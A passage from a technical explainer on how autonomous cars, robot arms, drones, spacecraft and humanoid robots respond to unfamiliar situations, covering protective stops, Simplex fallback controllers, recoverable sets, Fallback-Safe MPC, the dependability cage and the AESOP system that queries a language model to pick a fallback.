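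Fleets make the problem worse because their cars run the same software. Traffic can flow around one stopped car, but an event that is unfamiliar to every car in a city may stop them all at once, as when Waymo vehicles waited at traffic lights that had lost power (covered in a later section). An engineer who assesses each stop separately will find every one acceptable and miss that together they block traffic across the city.

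The worst consequence is a blocked fire engine or ambulance. California's emergency-response provisions for autonomous vehicles came into force on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, 2026). The new rules let local officials keep driverless cars out of certain areas during emergencies (Rodriguez, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). This is a sensible remedy because it keeps the cars from having to stop there, but it works only for emergencies that officials already know about.

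### A protective stop for a robot arm

Stopping works much better for an industrial robot arm because the arm is bolted to the floor, comes to rest within a short distance, and has brakes that hold its joints still. Manufacturers call this reaction a protective stop.

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a stop helps. The robot policy π0.5 performed three simulated household tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. Each run lasted up to 15 seconds and counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

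Their monitor relies on a learned danger score. As long as the arm behaves as it did in training, the score should not rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it at every step by

1 + λδ

Here δ is the latest change in the danger score, and λ is a weight, computed only from earlier steps, that grows when the score has been climbing. If λ is 2 and the score rises by 0.1 at each step, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and reaches 4.3 after eight steps. The alarm threshold in this experiment began at about 3.7 and rose to 10 by the end of the run, so eight such steps near the start would trigger an alarm, while a single jump that soon reverses usually would not. After an alarm, the simulated robot set its motion command to zero and locked its joints.

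The researchers disturbed the arm in six ways, with 30 runs for each, and repeated every run with the stop switched on. They also ran 30 tests without any disturbance.

| Disturbance | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe without the stop | Unsafe with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement commands rotated by 90° | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Rotated by 137° | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Rotated by 180° | 25 | 24 | 5 |
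| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Hand pushed with 10 newtons | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand pushed with 25 newtons | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| All six disturbances (180 runs) | 137 | 83 (46%) | 19 (11%) |

The stop cut the share of unsafe runs from 46% to 11%. It interrupted none of the 30 normal runs, and the arm completed its task in 26 of them with or without the monitor. However, zero false alarms in only 30 runs is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 10%, by the 3/n rule.

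The disturbed runs raised 137 alarms, but at most 83 of the stopped runs would have become unsafe, so at least 54 stops halted an arm that would have stayed inside its box. Many of these stops didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, because an arm that moves sideways when commanded to move forwards can't put a bowl on a plate anyway. Under the light push, however, the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. None of those 30 runs became unsafe without the stop, yet half of them raised an alarm.

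Most of the remaining failures happened too quickly for the monitor to prevent. In some runs, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. Raising the early thresholds reduces interruptions but leads to more late stops. With a constant threshold of 10, 22% of the disturbed runs were unsafe despite the stop, compared with 36% when the threshold started far higher and fell to 10.

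All six disturbances were injected faults or outside forces that changed how the arm's commands became movement, while the scene kept its usual drawer, bowl and bottle. The monitor also read the exact positions and speeds of the arm and the objects from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate many of these from its cameras, and an unfamiliar object might make both the estimate and the danger score wrong. Cao and colleagues trained the score on only 20 undisturbed runs per task, so the score also has a narrow training environment. Their result is good evidence that stopping works for an arm once an alarm arrives in time, but it gives little reason to expect a timely alarm when the arm meets something new.

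### Machines that cannot simply stop

Some machines have no equivalent of the parking brake. The table shows the closest thing to a stop that each type has.

| Machine | Closest equivalent to stopping | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Lock the joints | Indefinitely |
| Car on a city street | Park at the kerb | Until somebody moves it |
| Multirotor drone | Hover | Minutes, until the battery runs low |
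| Airliner | Circle, then land | Until its fuel runs low |
| Spacecraft between planets | Safe mode | Often days or weeks |
| Spacecraft entering orbit | None | – |

For a car, stopping is simpler than continuing the trip, but an aeroplane can only stop by landing, which is the hardest part of the flight. It needs forward speed to stay in the air, and if the crew breaks off a landing, it must still land somewhere before its fuel runs out. Its closest equivalent to a minimal risk condition is standing on a runway, and reaching one takes navigation, communication and a controlled descent. If the pilot is incapacitated, Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, has to choose an airport, fly there, land and bring the aircraft to a halt.

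A multirotor drone can hover, which looks like standing still, but its motors have to work the whole time and its flight controller has to know which way is up. Hovering is useful for buying a minute to decide something. (The next section covers the plans that drones can switch to after that.)

Like the robot arm, a spacecraft travelling between planets can stop its normal work and wait safely for help. When its software detects a problem that it can't resolve, the craft enters safe mode. It turns off whatever it does not need, points its solar panels at the Sun, keeps a radio link available and waits for instructions from Earth. It may still be moving at several kilometres per second, but this is safe because its path is predictable and clear of obstacles. NASA's Jupiter probe Juno entered safe mode in October 2016 after its computer restarted about 13 hours before a close pass of the planet.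 It lost the observations planned for that pass but was undamaged and continued its mission for years.

The same reaction could have ended that mission three months earlier, on 4 July 2016, when Juno had to fire its main engine for 35 minutes to slow down enough for Jupiter's gravity to capture it. If the engine had stopped too early, the probe would have flown past the planet. Radio signals took 48 minutes to reach Earth, so the burn was over before anyone there could know it had begun. For such manoeuvres, engineers usually program a spacecraft to recover from a fault and resume the burn by itself instead of waiting for help.

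Even then, continuing is not always right. In December 2010, the Japanese probe Akatsuki was firing its engine to enter orbit around Venus when a blocked valve upset the fuel mixture and the craft began to turn off course. Its software shut the engine down less than three minutes into a planned twelve-minute burn. Akatsuki missed Venus and spent five years circling the Sun, but it survived. In December 2015, its controllers put it into orbit around Venus using the small thrusters meant for turning the craft. Continuing the original burn with a damaged engine might have saved the plan or destroyed the probe.

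These were all faults, but the same constraint applies to novel situations. The right reaction depends on what the machine is doing, just as an aircraft with a failed autopilot goes around or lands depending on whether it has descended below the alert height. If a designer chooses a single response for each alarm, that response will be wrong in some phase of operation. In a phase that the machine must complete, it needs another way to continue.

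## Continuing on a simpler fallback system

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air when its software encounters something unfamiliar, but it may be able to keep flying on simpler software. Cars, drones and robots can do the same if they have a fallback, which is a controller, perception path or plan ready to replace the normal one. The machine then usually performs less well, so the closest term is fail-degraded, although strictly that term applies to faults. The hard part is deciding when to switch, because the machine can recover from only some situations by using the fallback.

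### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) summarises it as a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly, and they also have a much faster program that they can't verify. They can still use the fast one:

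1. The fast program may rearrange the list, but a protective layer stops it from adding, deleting or changing items.
2. A timer allows it only as long as its promised speed requires.
3. A checker goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order.
4. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list.

The output is correct whatever the fast program does. Steering a vehicle is harder because there may be no way to check whether a command is correct. In Sha's Simplex design, a capable but unverified controller proposes a command, and a monitor works out which states the machine could reach before the next check. If a simple, verified controller could still keep the machine safe starting from any of those states, the machine carries out the command. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

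The design appeals to engineers who work with machine learning because nobody has to verify the capable controller. That controller doesn't have to be software. In one of Sha's examples, it is a patient who presses a button for more painkiller after surgery, and the pump has to stay safe however often the patient presses it.

Sha also cites the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The 777 should always fly within the range in which these older laws could keep it stable, because otherwise they would be no use as a fallback. The fallback therefore limits normal flight even if the crew never needs it.

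The design requires that errors in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller gets computing time when it needs it.

### The recoverable set

Let S be the set of allowed states, for example all states in which a car isn't touching anything. The recoverable set R is smaller:

R = { x in S : if the fallback takes over at x, the machine stays in S from then on, for every disturbance the model allows }

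A car ten metres from a wall and driving towards it at 15 m/s is still in S, but it isn't in R because no controller can stop it in time.

Suppose the fallback simply brakes at a constant rate b. With speed v and distance d to a stationary obstacle, the car can stop in time when

h = d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0

While the car brakes, d and v²/(2b) both shrink by v metres per second, so h stays constant. A car that starts braking with h at 3 metres stops 3 metres from the obstacle. A function that proves this kind of claim is called a barrier certificate. It separates the recoverable states from the forbidden ones, and the fallback can never carry the machine across the boundary. Yang, Islam and colleagues use such functions in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* to find the recoverable set for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode.

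The monitor has to switch before the car reaches the edge of R, because the normal controller stays in charge until the next check. If the checks are Δt apart and the normal controller could accelerate at up to a in the meantime, it may keep control only while

d − vΔt − aΔt²/2 ≥ (v + aΔt)²/(2b)

At 15 m/s, with b at 5 m/s² and a at 3 m/s², the edge of R is 22.5 metres from the obstacle. The monitor has to switch at 24.9 metres if it checks ten times a second, and at 48.9 metres if it checks once a second. At the slower rate, the car would brake for many obstacles it could have avoided more gently.

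Staying safe may also not be enough if the fallback can't run for long, as with a drone hovering on its battery. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing designs for backup controllers set no deadline for bringing the machine back on course.

### Two ways novelty can defeat the switch

R is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 75 metres to stop from 15 m/s. A monitor that still uses 5 m/s² will not switch to the fallback until the obstacle is 24.9 metres away. The car will then hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s, even though the switch and the fallback both worked as designed.

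Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha describe the same weakness for physical failures, which can change how a system moves so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Their version adds a monitor for such uncertainty and a more robust fallback controller. Engineers can go further when they can list the possible changes. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (2021) simulates an underwater vehicle with six thrusters. A learned component identifies which thruster has lost power and roughly how much, a second program estimates whether that diagnosis is reliable, and the controller redistributes the thrust so the mission can continue. This works because the vehicle has six known thrusters, whereas nobody has a comparable list of novel scenes.

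The other weakness is that the monitor relies on an accurate estimate of the machine's state. If the learned perception places an obstacle at 80 metres when it is at 20, h comes out too large and the monitor leaves the normal controller in charge. Basic Simplex protects against a bad controller, but not against bad perception unless the monitor has a separate source of information.

### Fallback-Safe MPC

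*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses the loss of perception. One of its examples is a delivery drone that relies on a learned vision system. If the drone simply lands when its vision becomes unreliable, it could come down in a tree or on a busy road. The paper criticises earlier designs for assuming that some fallback is always safe.

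Fallback-Safe MPC builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Each time, it makes a normal plan that uses the learned perception and a fallback plan that relies only on measurements that remain available without that perception, such as the drone's own speed and tilt.

The fallback plan has to end in a recovery set, which the researchers write as X_R. This is a set of states in which the machine can remain safely without learned perception. If x is the current state, g(x) the measurements that still work, π_R the recovery controller, w a disturbance such as wind, and f the model that gives the next state, then X_R has to satisfy

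f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every permitted w

A drone that has landed in a field with its motors off meets this condition, because it stays where it is without seeing anything.

Let R(k) contain every state the machine could be in after k steps of the fallback plan, allowing for disturbances and for ordinary perception errors. X is the set of allowed states. The planner may choose an action only if

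- R(k) lies entirely within X for k = 0, 1, …, T,
- R(T+1) lies entirely within X_R, and
- the normal plan and the fallback plan begin with the same action.

The commands must also stay within what the motors can do. The method works because of the shared first action. If the alarm sounds one step after the machine carries out that action, the machine may have lost track of its position and be unable to make a new plan reliably. It can instead continue with the second step of the previous fallback plan, because it has already completed the first.

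In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it must not land, though it could land safely on either side. The planner slowed the drone before the road and let it cross only after finding a plan that would reach the far side without vision. A comparison controller that started looking for a landing plan only after vision failed came down on the road. In another simulation, the drone lost vision while landing, and the fallback was to climb away into open space. A drone can therefore need opposite fallbacks in different phases of one flight. Both simulations assumed a perfect alarm for vision failure.

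#### What the guarantee assumes

The safety proof relies on several assumptions:

- The measurements that the fallback uses stay correct.
- The model of the machine's motion is right, and disturbances stay within known limits.
- At the start, a fallback plan into the recovery set exists.
- The alarm comes no later than the first step at which the perception error exceeds a chosen bound.

A loose bound forces the machine to move cautiously all the time, while a tight one triggers the fallback more often.

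No detector can promise to be on time every time, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm by conformal prediction, using recorded runs in which perception did fail. If N is the number of those runs and δ the share of failures they are willing to miss, then

probability of staying safe for the whole run ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D

D measures how much the failures in use differ from those in the calibration runs, from 0 if they come from the same distribution to 1 if they have nothing in common. With δ at 8% and 49 recorded failures, the guarantee is 90% when D is 0 and 60% when D is 0.3. For a failure unlike any in the calibration runs, D could be close to 1, and then the formula guarantees nothing.

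#### The taxiing aircraft

The main test used a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway at constant speed while a neural network used camera images to estimate its heading and its distance from the centre line. The network's 40,000 training images all came from clear mornings. In 20 demonstration runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

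The fallback was to brake to a standstill, which required only the speed reading from the wheels. The novelty score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Perception counted as failed when the estimate was off by more than 7 degrees or 1.3 metres.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs in varied weather and at different times of day, then tested it on 900 more. The rate of missed failures stayed within the promised limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even when the limit was as low as 5%. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted would otherwise have ended in failure.

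This is strong evidence for conditions that are new to the perception network but not to the people who calibrate the alarm. For example, an operator who takes an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe can first make a few dozen trial runs to calibrate the alarm. The test doesn't cover conditions that nobody anticipated, because the calibration and test runs drew on the same mix of weather.

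This simulation also shows how a fallback can create a hazard that its definition of safety doesn't cover. Safe meant staying within six metres of the centre line, so a stationary aircraft would count as safe even if another aircraft were about to land on the same runway.

Braking needs very little information, so a vehicle can still do it if the camera fails. A fallback that continues the journey also has to detect other vehicles and people, so it is more likely to need the same sensors as the normal system and to have trouble with the same scene.

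### The dependability cage

The dependability cage, for which Rausch and colleagues designed their novelty detector, tries to keep a car driving with a second way of perceiving its surroundings. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe the current design, which works in stages:

1. Several different learned models each produce a list of nearby objects from camera, radar or lidar data.
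2. A function monitor compares these lists for objects inside a safe zone around the car. The zone depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance.
3. If one model's results differ too much from the others in an object's type, distance or size, a voter excludes that model. The car combines the results of the rest.
4. An anomaly monitor examines the raw sensor data for objects or behaviour that the training data lacked. The researchers' example is a cyclist doing a wheelie.
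5. If it finds any, a switch replaces all the learned models with a rule-based lidar program.
6. The car then continues under restrictions or carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

Either monitor also starts a recording when it raises an alarm.

Voting can't correct a mistake that the models share, so the anomaly monitor is meant for scenes where all of them may be unreliable.

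The rule-based program groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and compares each cluster with fixed shapes and sizes. It classifies a rectangle as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. The program has no training data to forget or misgeneralise, and engineers can inspect every rule.

The fallback's simplicity also limits it. It still needs the lidar, so fog or dirt that affects a learned lidar model can affect the fallback too. A cylinder is a poor description of a person lying on the road. The program might still register an obstacle without classifying it, but it could easily miss a low one. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of an earlier cage in which removing ground points by height did not always separate the road surface from relevant objects. The cage also had to filter out "ghost points"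 where nothing was there. Stronger filtering prevents needless stops, but it could remove a real object that returns only a few points.

#### Driving modes

The 2023 version gives the car five driving modes, and a component called mode control selects among them.

| Mode | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | The car drives normally, with a large safe zone | The driving system |
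| Limited autonomous | The car drives more slowly, with a smaller safe zone | The driving system and a safety driver |
| Remote manual | A person drives from a control centre | That person |
| In-place manual | A person in the car drives | That person |
| Emergency stop | The car brakes to a standstill | The safety driver |

The safe zone has an inner clear zone and a somewhat larger focus zone around it. In later descriptions of the cage, the car uses the focus zone for full autonomy and only the clear zone in degraded modes. A slower car needs less room to stop, so it can pass through a gap that would be too narrow at normal speed.

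*Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues, 2023) reports a demonstration of such a fallback in Hamburg in 2022. A delivery vehicle made an emergency stop one metre from a parked car that partly blocked its route. A remote operator then had to select a degraded mode, limited autonomous driving, before the vehicle drove past. The cage detected an obstacle rather than novelty, since neither 2023 version included the novelty monitor. Aniculaesei and colleagues call the emergency stop a fail-safe reaction and leave driving around the obstacle to future work.

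#### The 2026 car tests

Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. To test the function monitor, they fixed a poster of a car to a box and put the box in the road. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model found only a few scattered points and no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

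The car had only these two models, so there was no majority to show which one to trust, just as with two autopilots. Testing the voter would require at least three models.

To test the anomaly monitor, an actor lay on the road in the car's path. The training data included pedestrians, but none in this position. Using only the camera, the monitor flagged the person as an anomaly. The car then made an emergency stop and recorded the scene.

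The evaluation consists of these two staged scenarios, although the paper's abstract refers to "extensive vehicle testing". It was qualitative and reported no rates of missed or false alarms, and the researchers tested each monitor separately. Both alarms led to an emergency stop. The researchers state that they did not validate the automatic switch to the rule-based path. The tests therefore show that the monitors can stop a real car, but not yet that the car can continue safely on its fallback.

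#### Retraining after an event

The researchers then retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the scenario. This time the model recognised the person on the ground as a pedestrian. The anomaly monitor raised no alarm, and the cage did not trigger an emergency stop.

This is the right outcome only if the ordinary planner now brakes for the person. Before the retraining, the cage would have stopped the car even if the recogniser had failed, but now the person's safety depends on the recogniser and the planner. If retraining makes people on the ground familiar to the detector while the recogniser still misses some of them, the car loses its warning and still can't reliably recognise them.

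Success in a repeat of the recorded scene is weak evidence that the model has learned the general case. Before engineers let the alarm go silent, they should test the recogniser on recordings kept out of the retraining that show other people, clothes, postures and lighting. They should also repeat the old tests, because training on new examples can worsen performance on familiar ones. The fallback still has to handle the first encounter, because retraining happens only afterwards.

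### Learning the recoverable set of a humanoid robot

The recoverable set for a braking car can be written in one line of algebra, but a humanoid robot's can't, because whether the robot regains its balance can depend on whether a foot slips or grips. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) showed how to learn the set from simulation instead.

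Their robot, a Unitree G1, has a normal walking controller and a separate balancing controller as its fallback. The monitor estimates whether the balancing controller could bring the robot to a stable standstill within three seconds, or 150 time steps. If g(x) measures how far state x is from standing still and upright, the monitor learns

V(x) = expected value of the smallest g reached in the next 150 steps

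If g is 0 for standing still and 1 for everything else, V is the probability that the robot fails to recover. This is weaker than Simplex's definition of R, which covers every permitted disturbance. Feng and colleagues chose an average because the worst combination of disturbances can overpower a humanoid, so requiring recovery from every combination would leave a recoverable set too small to be useful.

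Examples near the edge of the set are hard to collect. Ordinary walking rarely reaches it, and placing the simulated robot in arbitrary poses can push its limbs into other objects and corrupt the physics. The researchers therefore trained an "explorer" that pushes the torso and alters the hip movements to reach unfamiliar states, while avoiding those from which the robot clearly can't recover. From each new state, they ran the balancing controller and recorded the outcome. After 30 rounds, the monitor identified 89% of recoverable states after strong pushes, up from 67%.

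The monitor treats any state it remains uncertain about as unrecoverable and hands control to the balancing controller. Each row of the table shows results from 4,096 simulated walks. The degraded walker had heavy sensor noise and moments without any sensor data.

| Walker | Longest push | Falls without the monitor | Falls with the monitor | Runs with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
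| Healthy | 0.15 s | 3.0% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | none | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The fallback helped most when the normal controller was the problem, as with the degraded walker. It helped much less when a healthy walker received a strong push, perhaps because the push had often moved the robot out of the recoverable set. However, in at least 58% of the degraded walker's undisturbed runs, the robot switched to the fallback although it would not have fallen otherwise.

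Under the strongest pushes, the monitor confidently predicted a fall an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That might be enough time for the robot to protect itself, but not for a person to step in.

Treating unfamiliar states as unrecoverable is sensible because it triggers the switch early. However, the balancing controller is also untested in those states, so the switch has to happen while the robot is still in a state where the fallback is known to work. The simulations varied properties such as friction and body mass, but a surface outside the simulated range could reduce the set of states the robot can recover from without changing the monitor's estimate. The researchers note that their estimates are uncalibrated. They demonstrated the system on a real G1 but reported no measured fall rates for it.

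### A learned corrector or a simple retreat?

A fallback can also take over briefly, get the machine out of trouble and hand control back. In October 2026, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues asked in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* whether such a fallback needs to be learned. They ran the robot policy π0.5 on four simulated tasks and compared 3,888 pairs of runs, with and without intervention.

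The learned corrector is a small neural network that reads only the robot's joint angles. It takes control for 40 steps when the arm seems to have stalled. The simple alternative uses no learning or planning. It moves the joints back to where they were 120 steps earlier, also within 40 steps.

On one task, hitting a block with a hammer, the interventions had these effects:

| Intervention | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
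|---|---|
| Learned corrector after a stall | +13.5 |
| Retreat after a stall | +14.9 |
| Retreat at a fixed time | +15.3 |
| Pausing, or one fixed movement | less than 2 either way |
| Complete new plan from the simulator's own data | about −15 |

The last two rows come from smaller tests, and the figure for the new plan is rough. On the other three tasks, neither the corrector nor the retreat produced a detectable gain.

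The researchers detected no difference between the corrector and the retreat, but they do not claim that the two are equivalent, because the uncertainty sometimes exceeded the five-point limit they had set in advance. Even so, anyone who proposes a learned corrector should now have to show that it performs better than a retreat.

Of the runs that had failed without the corrector, 63.5% succeeded after it stepped in. But 43.2% succeeded when the researchers simply reran the original policy without any intervention, because the policy chooses its movements partly at random. Studies that count every success after an intervention as a rescue will therefore overstate the intervention's value.

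An intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. If b is the normal success rate, ρ the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and β the share of successes that it turns into failures, then

change in success rate = ρ(1 − b) − βb

For the hammer task this gives 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54, a gain of 13.5 points. The change is positive only if ρ/β exceeds b/(1 − b). A policy that succeeds half the time benefits whenever the fallback is more likely to rescue a failing run than to spoil a successful one. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time benefits only if ρ is more than 99 times β, so a fallback for a good system must spoil very few successful runs.

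On one of the other tasks, placing one object to the left of another, the retreat spoiled successful runs 12.6 percentage points more often than a plain rerun did. In the simulator this only means a failed task, but Sheng and colleagues warn that on a real robot, a retreat at the wrong moment could cause a collision. They didn't test a physical robot. A stalled arm also isn't necessarily in a novel scene, so the result is better evidence about recovering from failure than about handling novelty.

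### Returning to normal operation

The systems in this section differ in when, or whether, they return control. Fallback-Safe MPC never does so within a run. The humanoid's balancing controller keeps control until the robot stands still, and the corrector returns it after 40 steps. Shortening the corrector's takeover to 20 steps reduced success on the hammer task by about five points, while lengthening it to 80 reduced success on a task with a QR code by more than six.

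In the dependability cage, only a person can release the emergency stop. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken-down car that partly blocks a motorway lane. A remote operator slows the automated car as it passes and restores full autonomy afterwards.

That is a good moment to return because the reason for the caution has clearly gone. A silent alarm is weaker evidence. The strange object may only have left the camera's view. Before returning control, a system should check three things:

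- The cause of the alarm has passed, or someone has identified it as harmless.
- The machine is far enough inside the recoverable set that the fallback could take over again at the next check.
- The normal controller can cope with the current position. A policy that learned from cars in flowing traffic may never have started from a standstill at an angle across a lane.

If the system returns to the main controller too early, the alarm may sound again immediately, and control can pass back and forth repeatedly. Each switch can cause a jolt of braking or steering that confuses other drivers. Repeated switching can also make a machine unstable, even when both controllers are stable on their own.

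Switching between a normal controller and a fallback can make errors grow, even if either controller alone would remove them. Suppose a car has a sideways error p and a heading error q, in suitable units. At each step, the normal controller changes (p, q) to (2q, 0), and the fallback changes it to (0, 2p). Either controller alone removes any error within two steps. But if the car starts at (1, 0) and the controllers alternate, beginning with the fallback, the errors become (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0). The error doubles at every step because each controller needs two steps to remove it but runs for only one before the switch.

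The error disappears if each controller has to stay active for at least two steps, which engineers call a minimum dwell time. They can also use hysteresis, which means setting separate thresholds for leaving the main controller and returning to it. The system might switch to the fallback when the novelty score exceeds 0.8 but return only after the score has stayed below 0.5 for ten seconds. A score that hovers around 0.8 then causes one switch instead of dozens.

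The minimum time should apply mainly to handing back control. If the machine is about to leave the recoverable set, the fallback has to take over immediately, however recently it handed back control. A limit on the number of returns handles the remaining cases. For instance, after a third alarm within a minute, a car could stay on its fallback until it reaches a suitable place to stop.

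## Interpreting the novelty or adapting to it before acting

No single fallback is right every time an autonomous system detects something unfamiliar. Suppose a delivery drone is about to land when its camera picks up an unfamiliar object below. If the object is another drone standing on the landing pad, the delivery drone should land somewhere else, or stay in the air if the alternative pad is occupied too. If the object is a computer keyboard lying near the pad, the delivery drone should land as planned.

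Working out what the unfamiliar thing is takes time and can go wrong, so it isn't always worthwhile. Suppose the right reaction results in 5 units of harm and the wrong one in 100, and that landing is right for half of all surprises and hovering for the other half. A drone that always lands then averages 52.5 units of harm. One that interprets the situation first and picks the right reaction 90% of the time averages 14.5, so it does better if the delay adds less than 38 units. But if hovering is right for 90% of surprises, a drone that always hovers also averages 14.5, and interpretation gains nothing. When harm depends only on whether the reaction is right, as it does here, a drone that interprets first has to be wrong less often than one using the best fixed reaction, by enough to offset the delay.

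### AESOP

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, present a system called AESOP that lets a language model choose the fallback. It builds on Fallback-Safe MPC, which three of the researchers had published a year earlier. It works as follows:

1. Before the mission, engineers collect observations from periods when the robot worked reliably. Software turns each one into a short text that lists the visible objects and where they are.
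2. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
3. During the mission, the robot does the same with its current view and looks for the closest match among the stored embeddings. If even that match is too different, it raises an alarm.
4. The alarm starts a query to a large language model. The prompt describes the robot, its task, the objects in view and the available fallbacks. The model answers that the robot should continue, or names one of the fallbacks.
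5. Until the answer arrives, the robot follows a path from which it can still carry out every fallback on offer.
6. It then resumes its task or commits to the chosen fallback.

If e is the embedding of the current scene and e₁, e₂, … are the stored ones, the simplest novelty score is

s = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (|eᵢ| |e|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A scene with an exact match in the store scores −1, and less familiar scenes score higher. In most tests, the researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores the stored scenes get when compared with one another.

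AESOP's planner makes it safe to wait for the language model's answer. As in Fallback-Safe MPC, the normal plan and the fallback plans begin with the same action. The planner computes one plan for each fallback, ending in a region where the robot can stay, and keeps these plans identical for K, the longest time the language model should need. After an alarm, the robot follows the shared part of these plans until the answer is due. A drone choosing between a field and a car park usually slows down and descends, because at full speed it would soon be unable to reach one of them.

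The proof shows that if a plan exists at the start, the robot stays within its physical limits, always has at least one fallback, and within a fixed time after the alarm reaches the region the language model picked. It assumes that the language model answers within time K and that the robot moves exactly as its motion model predicts. In a test on a real drone, the motion model left out the cushion of air that forms under a drone near a surface. During one landing, this air cushion and a gap in the position tracking made the drone jump upwards before it touched down.

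The proof also guarantees only that one fallback will stay reachable during normal flight. If no others are reachable, the language model can only choose whether to continue or use that fallback. In the experiments, several simple fallbacks stayed reachable.

### How far a vehicle moves during the delay

A vehicle moving at a constant speed v covers a distance of vK while it waits K seconds for an answer. In simulation, Sinha and colleagues assumed a delay of 1.5 seconds and the drone averaged about 2.5 m/s, so it would cover about 3.75 metres. For the real drone, they sent 500 test queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo and set K at 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95% of the answers. They also limited the drone to 1 m/s. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average.

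| Speed | 1.5 s | 4.3 s | 18.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (the real drone's limit) | 1.5 m | 4.3 m | 18.9 m |
| 2.5 m/s (the simulated drone) | 3.8 m | 10.8 m | 47 m |
| 15 m/s (a car in town) | 22.5 m | 64.5 m | 284 m |
| 30 m/s (a car on a motorway) | 45 m | 129 m | 567 m |

If the vehicle brakes at rate b while it waits and is still moving when the answer arrives, it covers vK − bK²/2. A car that slows gently from 15 m/s, at 2 m/s², travels 46 metres in 4.3 seconds and is still moving at 6.4 m/s. If it brakes at 5 m/s² instead, it stops before the answer arrives. An interpreter this slow can't decide in time whether a car should brake for something 30 metres ahead, but it can help decide what the car does once it has slowed down. These delays are for models from 2024, and a faster model would shorten the distances.

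With K set this way, about one answer in twenty would arrive late, although none did during the flights. Sinha and colleagues don't specify what the robot should do when an answer is late. Engineers could program a default, but the robot would then rely on a fixed fallback in those cases.

### What the AESOP tests measured

The researchers tested the alarm and the language model separately on written scenes. The hardest set described what an air taxi might encounter, such as a flock of birds or a burning rooftop. An embedding model with 110 million parameters, small enough to run on board, classified 93% of the scenes correctly as familiar or unfamiliar. GPT-4 scored 86% with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. The small model had an advantage because it compared each scene with the robot's own experience, while GPT-4 had to infer what was normal for the robot.

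For deciding whether an unfamiliar scene was dangerous, size mattered more:

| Model | Dangerous scenes caught | False alarms on harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% |

The most accurate option was by far the slowest, so the real drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was less accurate but returned an answer in time.

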